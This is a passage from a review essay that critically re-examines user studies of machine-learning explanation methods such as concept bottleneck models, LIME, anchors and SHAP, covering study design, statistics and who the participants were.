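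Neither measure involves the model's output. A participant could match every yellow beak without learning whether the beak raised or lowered the score for "hornbill", or what the model would predict if the beak were black. Sun and colleagues ran both kinds of test and found that methods with similar results on one can differ on the other. People found the odd one out among four beer reviews 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's concepts and 48% with Concept-Shap's, but they predicted 95% of the outputs with ProtoTEx and only 83% with Concept-Shap.

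A method can score well on recognition by leaving out what a user most needs to see. Elisha and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well sets of concepts corresponded to their categories, and the average rating was 8.5 out of 10. But ConEx discards concepts that overlap too little with the object in the photograph. It would probably discard the snow behind a wolf, so its explanation would list fur and ears even if the classifier relied on the snow.

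## Concept explanations with dermatologists and with blackjack players

In most of the experiments so far, people could read a concept explanation but not change it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts and then uses them to predict its answer, so a person can correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 12 dermatology doctors and trainees and with 104 blackjack players. Players who saw concepts chose somewhat better moves than players who saw only the model's suggestion, but there is no good evidence that correcting the concepts helped anyone.

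### Concepts first, then the answer

TCAV looks for concepts inside a network that somebody has already trained. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead built the concepts into the network. One part, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values, and another part, f, turns those values into the answer:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The only input to f is the concepts, so it can't use anything else in the image. For knee X-rays, f predicted how severe a patient's arthritis was from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

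Suppose a simplified model computes a score of 2 × (bone spur) + 1.5 × (narrow joint) − 1.5 and predicts severe arthritis if the score is positive. For one X-ray, g gives "bone spur" a value of 0.9 and "narrow joint" 0.2, so the score is 0.6 and the model predicts severe arthritis. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The score drops to −1.2, and the model no longer predicts severe arthritis.

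Training such a model requires examples labelled with concepts as well as answers. If developers train the two parts together and put too much weight on the final answer, the number called "bone spur" may stop tracking bone spurs. In one model of this kind, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse. Corrections worked best when Koh and colleagues trained the parts separately, as Furby and colleagues also did.

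With well-trained models, the gains from correction were large. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error on the knee X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Software, rather than a person, made these corrections by copying the true values from the dataset. Koh and colleagues said careful studies with people would be needed to show that a radiologist and a model together could beat either alone.

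Researchers still often simulate users' corrections. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), software strengthened the concepts that an image's labels marked as present, which raised accuracy on a large set of photographs from 81.74% to 87.06%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports simulated corrections with true values. A real user may overlook a wrong concept, change a right one, or not use the controls at all.

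### Twelve doctors and ten skin images

The doctors and trainees worked in Wales, and all said they could diagnose skin diseases from images. Each looked at ten photographs and diagnosed each one as either malignant melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then a diagnosis. It was 88% accurate on its test data but got only seven of these ten images right.

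Every doctor saw the diagnosis and the concepts, and could move a slider for each concept between "not present" and "present". The six who also saw a saliency map for each concept diagnosed 81.7% of the images correctly (49 of 60), compared with 75.0% (45 of 60) for the six without maps (one-tailed p = .09). Chance could easily account for this difference, although Furby and colleagues write that the maps aided decision-making.

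Both groups scored above the model's 70%, but the experiment can't show whether the concepts helped the doctors. No group diagnosed the images without the model, so the doctors may have done just as well alone, and no group saw the model's diagnosis without the concepts. In written comments, a third of the doctors questioned the concepts' meaning or usefulness.

### Blackjack with an accurate and a degraded model

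In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. At each turn, the players in this experiment could take another card, stop, or give up the hand for a smaller loss. The model read the cards from a picture and suggested a move. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide.

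The 104 players were mostly university staff and students, ranging from novices to skilled amateurs. Each played one game without the model and 14 with it. Half of them had an accurate model, which chose the right move 98.9% of the time in tests. The others had a model that the researchers had trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. It often misread those cards in the experiment, and its accuracy in tests was 81.3%. (The paper later gives 99.8% and 96.4% as the accuracy of the models' moves, but those figures are for the concepts.)

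There were four versions of the display for each model, with 13 people in each of the eight groups:

| What players saw | Correct moves, accurate model | Correct moves, degraded model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and three concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, all concepts and sliders | 83.8% to 86.6% | 75.7% to 84.3% |
| Move, all concepts, sliders and saliency maps | 83.4% | 83.5% to 86.6% |

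Some cells show a range because Furby and colleagues published separate averages for players who moved a slider and players who didn't, without reporting how many of each were in every group. The group's overall average must lie between the two.

Averaged over both models, players who saw three concepts did 4.9 percentage points better than players who saw only the suggested move, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant (one-tailed p = .042). Yet they write in the abstract that people's increased agreement with the model "did not translate to a significant increase in task accuracy".

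These statements are compatible if the abstract refers to correcting concepts. Players who moved sliders were not significantly more accurate than players who had no sliders (p = .27) or players who had sliders but didn't move them (p = .195). The p-value of .042 is for seeing concepts without being able to change them. The abstract doesn't make this distinction, so a reader could wrongly conclude that concepts had no significant effect of any kind.

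Still, .042 is weak evidence. It comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected. The usual two-tailed p-value would be about .084, with a 95% interval for the benefit of roughly −1 to +10 points. The paper also reports ten p-values, including this one, and mentions no correction for multiple tests.

People with sliders did no better than people who saw only three concepts. Based on the published averages, the 52 people with sliders made about 83.4% of their moves correctly, compared with 86.2% for the 26 people who saw three concepts. This difference could be due to chance. It could also come from either the sliders or the number of concepts shown, because the slider groups saw all the concepts, according to the fuller account in Furby's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025).

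### Who moved the sliders

Only 23 of the 52 players with sliders ever moved one. Comparing these 23 with the other players is not a randomised test of corrections, because they chose to use the sliders. They may have been keener or more attentive, or may have noticed more of the model's mistakes, and any of these could affect their accuracy even if the sliders did nothing.

The published comparison also seems to have its labels reversed. The paper's table gives 83.3% accuracy for the 23 players who moved a slider and 84.7% for the 81 who didn't. Those figures would average 84.4%, but the reported average for all players is 83.6%. Swapping the labels gives the reported average and fits the paper's remark that people who made corrections tended to be more accurate.

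In the groups with sliders but no saliency maps, people who moved a slider did better than people who didn't when the model was degraded (84.3% against 75.7%), but worse when it was accurate (83.8% against 86.6%). Furby and colleagues suggest that corrections made people trust the accurate model too much. This explanation is strange because a player who always followed the accurate model's original suggestions would have been right about 99% of the time. Trusting the model could have hurt players only if they gave it wrong concepts and then followed its new suggestion.

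People often moved sliders to see what would happen. The researchers counted a change as an error correction if the person moved that slider once and set it close to either end. By that definition, only 83 of the players' 243 changes and 48 of the doctors' 93 were corrections. Including both kinds of change, only 29 of the players' changes and 14 of the doctors' affected the model's answer. In Koh and colleagues' simulation, every change replaced a predicted value with the true one, so people's smaller gains are unsurprising.

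### A larger experiment with the missing groups

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise both experiments for having no group that worked without a model. They also object to the blackjack sliders, because a halfway setting makes little sense for a yes-or-no fact such as whether the dealer's card is worth 10. Their own experiments had 705 participants from Prolific and used boxes that people could switch on or off.

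In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions. Each person judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
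|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing concepts with the model's answer raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points over showing the answer alone, but none of these differences was significant. The gain in blackjack was similar, so concepts may well give lay people a small benefit. When the model was wrong about emails, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = .047).

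People mostly changed the concepts that needed correcting. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the average for that condition in the sparrow task to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone (p = .049).

This comparison has the same weakness as the one between blackjack players, because it drops the less active people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who changed concepts may have been more motivated. They doubt that this explains the whole gain, since leaving out the inactive people made no difference in the email task. But motivation could matter more in an unfamiliar task, where people have to study the pictures closely.

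### Agreement with the model

Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a proxy for trust. Players agreed more often when they saw three concepts than when they saw only the suggested move (p = .036 overall). Agreement was 84.5% with concepts and 79.8% without them for the accurate model, and 73.9% and 70.4% for the degraded one.

Corrections appeared to have opposite effects in the two experiments. The researchers report that doctors agreed with the model less often on images where they had moved a slider (p = .03), while players agreed more often on such moves (p = .041). However, moving a slider can make the model change its answer several times, so the result depends on which answer counts:

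| Agreement with | Doctors, no slider moved | Doctors, slider moved | Players, no slider moved | Players, slider moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original answer | 81.8% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Its final answer | 81.8% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 83.3% |
| Any answer it gave | 81.8% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 86.7% |

The two p-values seem to come from different rows. Recalculating from the published percentages gives about .03 for doctors on either the original or the final answer, but players reach about .04 only in the "any answer" row. The players showed almost no difference on the original answer. In the "any answer" row, the doctors' difference shrinks to less than 4 points, which could easily be chance.

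Each measure also has its own problem. The doctors had seen the model's original answer before they touched the sliders, so they may have made corrections because they already disagreed with it. Counting a match with any of the model's answers favours people who move sliders, because every new answer gives them another chance to match. For example, a player who has seen the model suggest both taking a card and stopping can disagree only by giving up the hand.

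Participants' final answers are the fairest basis for comparing the experiments. In those answers, the doctors still agreed less after moving a slider and the players agreed somewhat more, but the figures come from only 32 images and about 60 moves.

### Why the pair cannot isolate expertise

Furby and colleagues suspect that expertise explains the contrast. The doctors could use the model as a second opinion, while players who were unsure of themselves may have followed it. This is plausible, but much else differed between the experiments:

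| | Doctors | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnosing skin conditions from photographs | Choosing moves in a card game |
| Model's accuracy | 70% on the study's images | 98.9% or 81.3% in tests |
| Checking a concept | Takes medical training | Takes a look at the cards |
| Stakes if the task were real | A missed cancer | A lost hand |
| Groups without sliders | None | Four of eight |

Differences in model accuracy alone could produce different levels of agreement, whatever the participants' expertise. A doctor who diagnosed every image correctly would have agreed with the model's original answers 70% of the time. A perfect blackjack player would have agreed with the accurate model about 99% of the time, so the doctors had more reason to disagree.

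The experiments also did not compare people with and without machine-learning training. The doctors needed no knowledge of computing, and most were neutral or disagreed when asked whether they had good experience with it. Many of them were probably non-experts in machine learning, like many of the players, but their knowledge of the subject set them apart.

The blackjack experiment allows a comparison of people with different skill levels on the same task. Players' self-rated skill made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the model (p = .162) or chose the right move (p = .177). But none was a professional, and the accuracy figures by skill level in Furby's thesis cannot be right if the overall average is. Every skill level scored at least 89.2% with the accurate model and 80.5% with the degraded one, which would put the overall average above 84.8%, but the thesis reports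 83.6%. A cleaner test of expertise would have dermatologists and people without medical training diagnose the same images with the same model and the same choice of displays.

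## How task and scoring decide which explanation wins

Almost any two experiments in this field are as hard to compare as the ones on skin images and blackjack. No two rows in the table below have the same combination of task, explanations and baseline.

| Experiment | What people did | Explanations | Baseline | Answer required? | Which form led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | Chose the better of two models | LIME, simpler word lists | None | Yes | LIME |
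| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Rated a picture against its caption | Saliency maps only | None | Yes | No comparison |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018 | Predicted outputs | LIME, anchors | Same people, before explanations | No | Anchors on precision in 4 of 6 comparisons, LIME on coverage in all 6 |
| Hase and Bansal, 2020 | Predicted outputs for new and edited cases | LIME, anchors, three others | Same examples, unexplained | Yes | None clearly |
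| Van der Waa and colleagues, 2021 | Named the deciding factor, predicted advice, chose doses | Rules, examples | Advice alone | Yes | Rules for naming the factor, otherwise none |
| Sixt and colleagues, 2022 | Marked attributes as relevant or not | Unnamed concepts, counterfactuals | Example images | Yes | Examples and counterfactuals |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Rated models for use | Saliency maps, concept scores, training examples | Predictions alone | Yes | Concept scores for rejecting a faulty model, after a warning |
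| Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022 | Predicted outputs | Lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts | Example images | Yes | None clearly |
| Delaunay, 2024 | Ticked the features the model used | LIME, anchors, counterfactuals | Prediction alone | Any number of ticks | Rules, in one of two tasks |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Predicted the output for the explained text | Four kinds of concept explanation | Same text, unexplained | Yes | Concepts |
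| Furby and colleagues, 2025 | Chose blackjack moves | Concepts, with or without sliders | Suggested move alone | Yes | Three concepts, narrowly |
| *Rules or Weights?*, 2026 | Predicted outputs | Weights, decision trees, a mix | Guessing | Yes | Trees while in view, weights from memory on one dataset |
| Cau and Spano, 2026 | Decided on loans | SHAP scores, anchors, similar cases, counterfactuals | No help, or prediction alone | Yes | None clearly |

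None of these experiments compares importance scores, rules and concepts on the same task. Rules did best when people could skip cases, had to name features or could keep the rule in view, but had no clear advantage when people had to predict every output from memory or make their own decision. This pattern may partly reflect how people use rules, but some of it comes from the experimenters' choices.

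### Choices that can reverse a ranking

When people may skip cases, the ranking depends on the price of a mistake, as the 2018 results showed. If a right prediction earns one point and a wrong one costs k, the average score per case, with human precision p and perceived coverage c, is

c · (p − k(1 − p))

In the 2018 experiment, after one explanation on the census data, the score is 0.43 for anchors and 0.61 − 0.28k for LIME, where k is the number of points deducted per mistake. The anchor score doesn't depend on k because the students who used an anchor made no mistakes. LIME scores higher when k is below about 0.63, and anchors score higher when it is above that. Researchers who count only correct answers implicitly set k to zero.

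When people are tested on the same case that was just explained to them, the explanation can reveal the output, as it did with the beer reviews. Such a test can still be fair if the explanation doesn't contain the answer. Baer and colleagues left their highlighting visible during the test, but it marked only where a curve had its decisive peak or valley. People still had to look at the curve to see whether it was a peak or a valley, which determined the class.

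The baseline matters too, because the concept experiments showed that people can learn a lot from outputs alone. Sixt and colleagues point out that Twitter's users discovered that its image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. In their experiment, they gave every group the same number of images, so that no explanation could win by showing people more of them.

A question can also favor the explanation that uses the same terms. If people are asked which feature counted most against Maria, the loan applicant from the first section, those with her importance scores can read off "missed payments", while those with her rule have to guess between two conditions. If they are asked what the model will do with an applicant who has missed three payments and owes 50% of his income, those with the rule can answer at once, while those with the scores have to do sums. Only people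 with concept scores can look up whether payment trouble raises the model's tendency to refuse more consistently than a settled life does. All three are reasonable questions about the same model, and an experimenter could ask every group all of them.

Length is harder to equalise, because anchors are attractive partly for their short rules. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared explanations of a film review classifier. When the classifier could use 10,000 words, anchors averaged 1.4 words. The researchers asked 42 people to judge whether reviews were positive, with or without explanations as hints, and measured usefulness by response time. Anchors came out best, but one or two words are also quicker to read than a longer list.

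Their survey also confounded the type of explanation with how it was presented. According to its template, people saw anchors as a list of words to consider, without the if-then form, while the rules from a decision tree told them whether to choose "positive" or "negative". Which explanation did best also depended on the measure. Of the 39 people who gave a valid answer about which explanation they trusted most, 27 chose weights from a logistic regression and one chose the anchor.

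### The same scores in a different format

Studies that compare scores with rules often show the scores as a chart and the rules as a sentence, which makes it hard to separate the effect of content from that of format. Delaunay varied content and format separately, and Chakraborty and colleagues put the same content into three formats. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, ran into this problem while comparing two kinds of importance score for QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer.

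The simpler method, Occlusion-1, changes one feature to the value of a healthy baseline patient, keeps the others the same and records how much the predicted risk changes. SHAP makes the same comparison for many combinations of the other features and averages the results. One invented patient, Joyce, has a predicted risk of 31.9%. Without her difficulty swallowing, the risk would be 30.8 percentage points lower, and if she were 40 instead of 65, it would be 28.7 points lower. Her six Occlusion-1 effects add up to 108 points, far more than her predicted risk, because each risk factor raises the risk much more when the others are present. Her SHAP scores add up to the difference between her risk and the baseline patient's.

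In two studies, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students rated their understanding of the explanations from 0 to 10. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half also saw occlusion scores as charts, and the other half saw them as text.

| Explanation | General public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion, text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

With the text and chart formats combined, people felt they understood occlusion scores better than SHAP scores (p = .001 for the public, p = .004 for the students). Among the public, the whole advantage came from the text, since they rated occlusion text above SHAP charts (p = .001) but didn't rate occlusion charts significantly higher (p = .847). Rago and colleagues suggest that a preference for text may explain the entire effect. That fits the public better than the students, who rated occlusion charts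 and text about equally. The students' preference for occlusion charts over SHAP charts wasn't significant (p = .088), but it was not much smaller than their preference for occlusion text over SHAP charts.

No participant saw SHAP scores as text, because the researchers could not find a wording that was both faithful and readable. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of format from that of content. The higher ratings also did not go with better understanding. When asked to choose the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options, neither group did significantly better with occlusion than with SHAP. Only the students, when using occlusion scores, reliably did better than guessing.

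Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, used SHAP scores throughout and varied only the chart. In two experiments, 546 people answered questions about predicted house prices in Boston. The bar chart showed each feature's contribution as a separate bar. The waterfall plot joined the bars end to end, from the average price to the predicted price. The force plot put the bars in a single row, with the upward and downward contributions meeting at the prediction.

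People were about equally accurate with bar charts and waterfall plots, even on questions about how contributions add up, which waterfall plots are designed to show. They did worse with force plots, mainly when they saw one before any other chart. On the most basic questions, the odds of a right answer with a force plot were about half those with a bar chart. The gap looked smaller in the second experiment, which used a redesigned force plot, but that improvement could be due to chance. An experimenter who compared rules with SHAP scores in a force plot might therefore find an advantage for rules that would shrink if the scores were shown in a bar chart.

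### Explanations that people barely read

Format may also affect whether people follow advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then chose again. Most also saw importance scores, shown as a bar chart, text or coloured highlighting in the student's data.

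When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. The researchers estimate that, for people without experience of AI, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Both estimates are very imprecise, with intervals from 2 or less to above 20. Text persuaded these people almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

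Highlighting had no clear effect on switching, but it differed from the charts and text in more than format. The highlighting came from an earlier round, in which Spillner and colleagues fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and worked backwards to the scores, while the charts and text came from a real classifier. They nonetheless describe the three formats as having the same content.

The researchers had assumed that people would read the explanations carefully. To check, they hid an instruction in one of them, telling people to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI, and 87% missed it. They concede that they hid it too well. They also put it in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice already matched the AI's suggestion.

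The timings are better evidence. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. People were right 75% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds and 67% of the time when they took over 20 seconds, perhaps because they hurried through the easy cases.

Two explanations will produce the same results if people read neither. A tie between rules and importance scores in a decision task, such as the loan task, is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good, at least when the study doesn't report how long each group spent reading.

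### Correct explanations can differ, and others are wrong

LIME and anchors differ in how they calculate an explanation as well as how they present it, and they can pick out different words from the same text. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, applied both to classifiers so simple that the right explanation was obvious. One classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the largest weight and gives "not" and "bad" smaller, equal weights. The anchor is just "good", because that word alone guarantees the prediction. Both explanations are correct, but someone who saw only the anchor would have no reason to expect that "not" and "bad" together are also enough.

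Anchors can also leave out a word that the classifier's prediction depends on. Another classifier requires both "very" and "good". The anchor includes both words if "very" appears four times in a review, but only "good" if "very" appears five times. The software tests a rule by blanking out each word outside the rule with a probability of one half. Four copies of "very" all disappear in 1 of 16 altered reviews, so the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75%, just under the usual threshold of 95%. Five copies all disappear in only 1 of 32, which raises the precision to 96.9%. LIME removes every copy of a word at once, so repetition doesn't affect it in this way.

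Lopardo and Garreau also checked how well each method found the most important words in logistic models, whose true weights they knew. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, anchors scored 0.67 for restaurant reviews but only 0.22 for film reviews, and LIME did better overall. This test suits importance scores, because an anchor lists words that are sufficient for a prediction, which may not be the most important ones.

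The evidence that rules are less faithful than scores has a similar bias. Cesarini and colleagues imitated their film review classifier with simpler models and measured how often the outputs agreed. A logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, matched at least 99% of the outputs. A decision tree matched between 76% and 88%, depending on how many words were available. But the original classifier was linear, so a weighted sum was bound to imitate it well. The tree had only 20 rules, and it might have matched more outputs than the regression if the classifier had used thresholds. The researchers measured faithfulness one way for LIME and another way for anchors, so those figures aren't comparable.

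Baer and colleagues tested how much an explanation's correctness matters to people by keeping its form the same and shifting the highlighting away from the part of the curve that decided the class.

| Overlap with the decisive part | Outputs predicted correctly | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

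Guessing would score 50%. Scores drop 14.6 points from full to 70% overlap, more than twice LIME's 6-point lead over anchors in 2020 on the census records. So a difference in correctness between two methods could produce a lead of that size even if people found both forms equally easy to use.

With full overlap, some people predicted the outputs very well while others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Many people did not realise how little they had learned. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with full overlap.

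It is unclear where LIME or anchors would fall on this scale, because overlap is only one way to measure correctness and real explanations may be wrong in other ways. Researchers who compare forms of explanation could at least check whether the particular explanations they show are correct, since a result attributed to rules in general may be due to one faulty rule.

### Seeing more in an explanation than it contains

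People can also misread a correct explanation, and whether this affects how explanations rank depends on the test questions. In the 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues, which had 200 participants, the models predicted disease risk. Each explanation came with two statements, one that could be judged from the explanation and one that couldn't. One explanation was a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. The chart didn't show whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, so the correct answer for that statement was "cannot infer".

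When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, participants judged the statement correctly 68% of the time with feature importance, but only 53% with counterfactuals. When the explanation didn't settle it, participants recognised this 39% of the time with counterfactuals, significantly more often than with feature importance or either of the other two explanations. Which of the two looks better therefore depends on which kind of statement is tested.

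The researchers used just one statement of each type per explanation, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Errors in the explanations can't have caused the difference, because the models were simple enough to explain exactly. Overconfidence among people who misread explanations was clear for feature importance, but not for counterfactuals.

Collaris and colleagues found the same habit when they showed people SHAP charts and asked how a house's predicted price would change if one of its features increased. The answer couldn't be determined from the chart, yet 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime makes houses cheaper.

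Neither study had a separate group with if-then rules. A fair comparison with scores would include statements about cases that the rule doesn't cover.

### Fair tests with flawed models

If every model in a test is faulty, people can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. A fair bad-feature task therefore also needs a sound model as a control. Let H be the share of people who reject the faulty model and F the share who reject the sound one (false alarms). Suppose one explanation gives H = 80% and F = 60%, and another gives H = 60% and F = 15%. The first looks better if the test includes only the faulty model. But the second is much better at helping people tell the models apart, because its H − F is 45 points, compared with 20 for the first.

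Sixt and colleagues used only one model, but a similar calculation is possible because that model relied on some attributes and not on others. The table averages their published results over the three relevant attributes and over the two irrelevant ones.

| What people saw | Relevant attributes called relevant | Irrelevant attributes called relevant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example grid | 79.4% | 16.9% | +62.5 points |
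| Counterfactuals | 90.9% | 25.0% | +65.9 points |
| Concepts | 36.7% | 74.6% | −37.9 points |

People who saw counterfactuals scored 11.5 points higher at identifying relevant attributes than people who saw the grid, but subtracting false alarms reduced that lead to 3.4 points. People who saw the unnamed concepts were twice as likely to call an irrelevant attribute relevant.

Researchers also have to confirm that the faulty model has learned the flaw. The control model should be about as accurate on the cases people see, or they will recognize it by its mistakes. The example grid must also leave room for improvement. Before their main experiment, Sixt and colleagues checked with 50 people that the grid alone didn't make both biases easy to find.

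Participants shouldn't know there is a flaw to find, but a warning, a question that names the suspect feature, or an artificial-looking picture can alert them to it. Sixt and colleagues reject an earlier dataset for user studies because its images show objects such as dogs pasted onto unrelated backgrounds such as bamboo forests, which makes people likely to suspect the background. Asking separately what the model relies on and whether it is fit for use also helps, because people may notice a bias and still tolerate it.

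Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment came closest to this design, but the published medians can't show how many people rejected the sound model.

A fair model-choice task needs the same controls, presented as pairs of models. In some pairs, one model should have a confirmed flaw that makes it look more accurate on past data. In others, both models should be sound, and people should be free to answer that they see no important difference. Rejecting either of these sound models as flawed counts as a false alarm. In a few pairs, the better model should use features that look odd but are reliable, which was not the case in the 2016 experiment.

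## Who took part, and how far the results reach

Even a well-designed task shows only how its participants behaved. In this field, participants are mostly crowdworkers and students, and researchers often know little else about them. Many papers still draw conclusions about "users" or "people" in general.

### Whom researchers recruit

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of whether saliency maps help people perform tasks.

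| Participants | Share of the 68 studies |
|---|---|
| Lay people, mostly from Mechanical Turk | 61.8% |
| Not described | 16.2% |
| Domain experts | 8.8% |
| People with a technical background, such as computer science students | 7.4% |
| AI experts | 5.9% |

Müller assumes that the undescribed participants were also lay people, which would bring the share of lay people to 78%. Only six of the 68 studies tested domain experts.

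Researchers often assume that their participants are lay users. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022, of which 152 had only lay users as their intended audience. In 107 of those (70.4%), they found no sign that the researchers had asked participants about a technical background, so some of the participants may have been professional programmers.

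Peters and Carman also found that 88.2% of the 220 papers gave no reason for their sample size, and that 68.2% drew conclusions that went beyond the people studied. The second figure comes from a strict test, in which one general claim in the present tense, such as "users prefer", counted against a paper even if its other claims were more careful. Some of those papers may have been little more than carelessly worded. It is harder to excuse the 84 papers that generalised broadly about lay users without checking who their participants were.

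The review's finding on sample size is less certain than its others. Peters and Carman report no evidence that quantitative studies with broader conclusions had larger samples (r = .168, p = .061). When they left out papers that had not passed peer review, the correlation was .205 (p = .027). The two correlations are nearly the same and both suggest a weak link, but only the second is significant at the .05 level.

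Most explanation methods may never be tested with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. That is surely an undercount, because they searched only titles and abstracts for human studies, and Müller noticed that abstracts often don't mention user studies. Peters and Carman had already found 220 user studies by mid-2022. But as Suh and colleagues point out, even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Of their 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three domain experts.

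In their 2025 survey, Ziadeh and Knoche found that only 12 of 41 papers tested the domain experts the system was meant for. They want researchers to report participants' knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis separately, and to support self-ratings with facts such as qualifications or years in a job. Studies also tend to ask different groups different questions. According to the review *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), AI experts are almost absent from studies that assess whether a system seems transparent, so there is little to compare lay people's answers with.

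### What each kind of participant can show

Students with machine-learning training rarely get confused about the task, so experimenters who recruit them can test how an explanation affects readers who understand the set-up. The results don't show whether untrained readers would understand the set-up.

Crowdworkers are closer to the general public, but they have no stake in the outcome beyond, at most, a small bonus, and they earn more per hour by working fast. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that this explains part of the disagreement over automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice over one's own judgement. Five of the studies in their review that found this bias used Mechanical Turk workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found none used domain experts, on tasks that resembled their own work. This fits the idea that people check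 advice more carefully when the result matters to them, but the experts also knew more and did different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a stake.

Domain experts have a stake and know the subject, but explanations are harder to test on them because they can rely on their own knowledge instead. A doctor, for example, may be able to choose a treatment from the patient's data alone. Ziadeh and Knoche report that such experts rely less on explanations of single predictions and care more about how the model works overall.

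How much an explanation helps can also vary from one question to the next. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people without expertise in the subject judged whether a language model's answers were right and rated how familiar each problem was. On problems they could not solve, they did much better with an explanation than with the answer alone. This makes sense, because people who already know the solution can check the answer without help. But the study did not assign familiarity, so other differences between the problems may have contributed.

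People can also use their own knowledge to override an explanation. Suppose a loan officer reads that the model refused Maria, the applicant from the first section, because of her missed payments. The officer knows that a local employer paid its staff late that year, and grants the loan. Even if the officer turns out to be right, we can't tell from her decision alone whether the explanation helped her see what to discount or she ignored it.

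### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two experiments with the same professionals show that results can depend heavily on a study's design, even with the right participants. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three fraud analysts who reviewed payments to an online retailer. A model gave each payment a risk score, and the analysts handled the uncertain cases with mid-range scores. LIME, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP, the last two made for tree-based models, supplied importance scores for the six most influential features. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

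| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and risk score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, risk score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, risk score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, risk score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

The analysts were significantly faster with any of the explanations than with the payment data alone, but they were about as fast with just the risk score. They decided more accurately with explanations than with the score alone, though none of these gains was statistically significant. Pooling the three explanation methods gives an accuracy of 58.3%, compared with 51.0% for the score alone. The p-value is roughly .06 if one treats every decision as independent, which is suggestive at best. The analysts were most accurate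 with the payment data alone.

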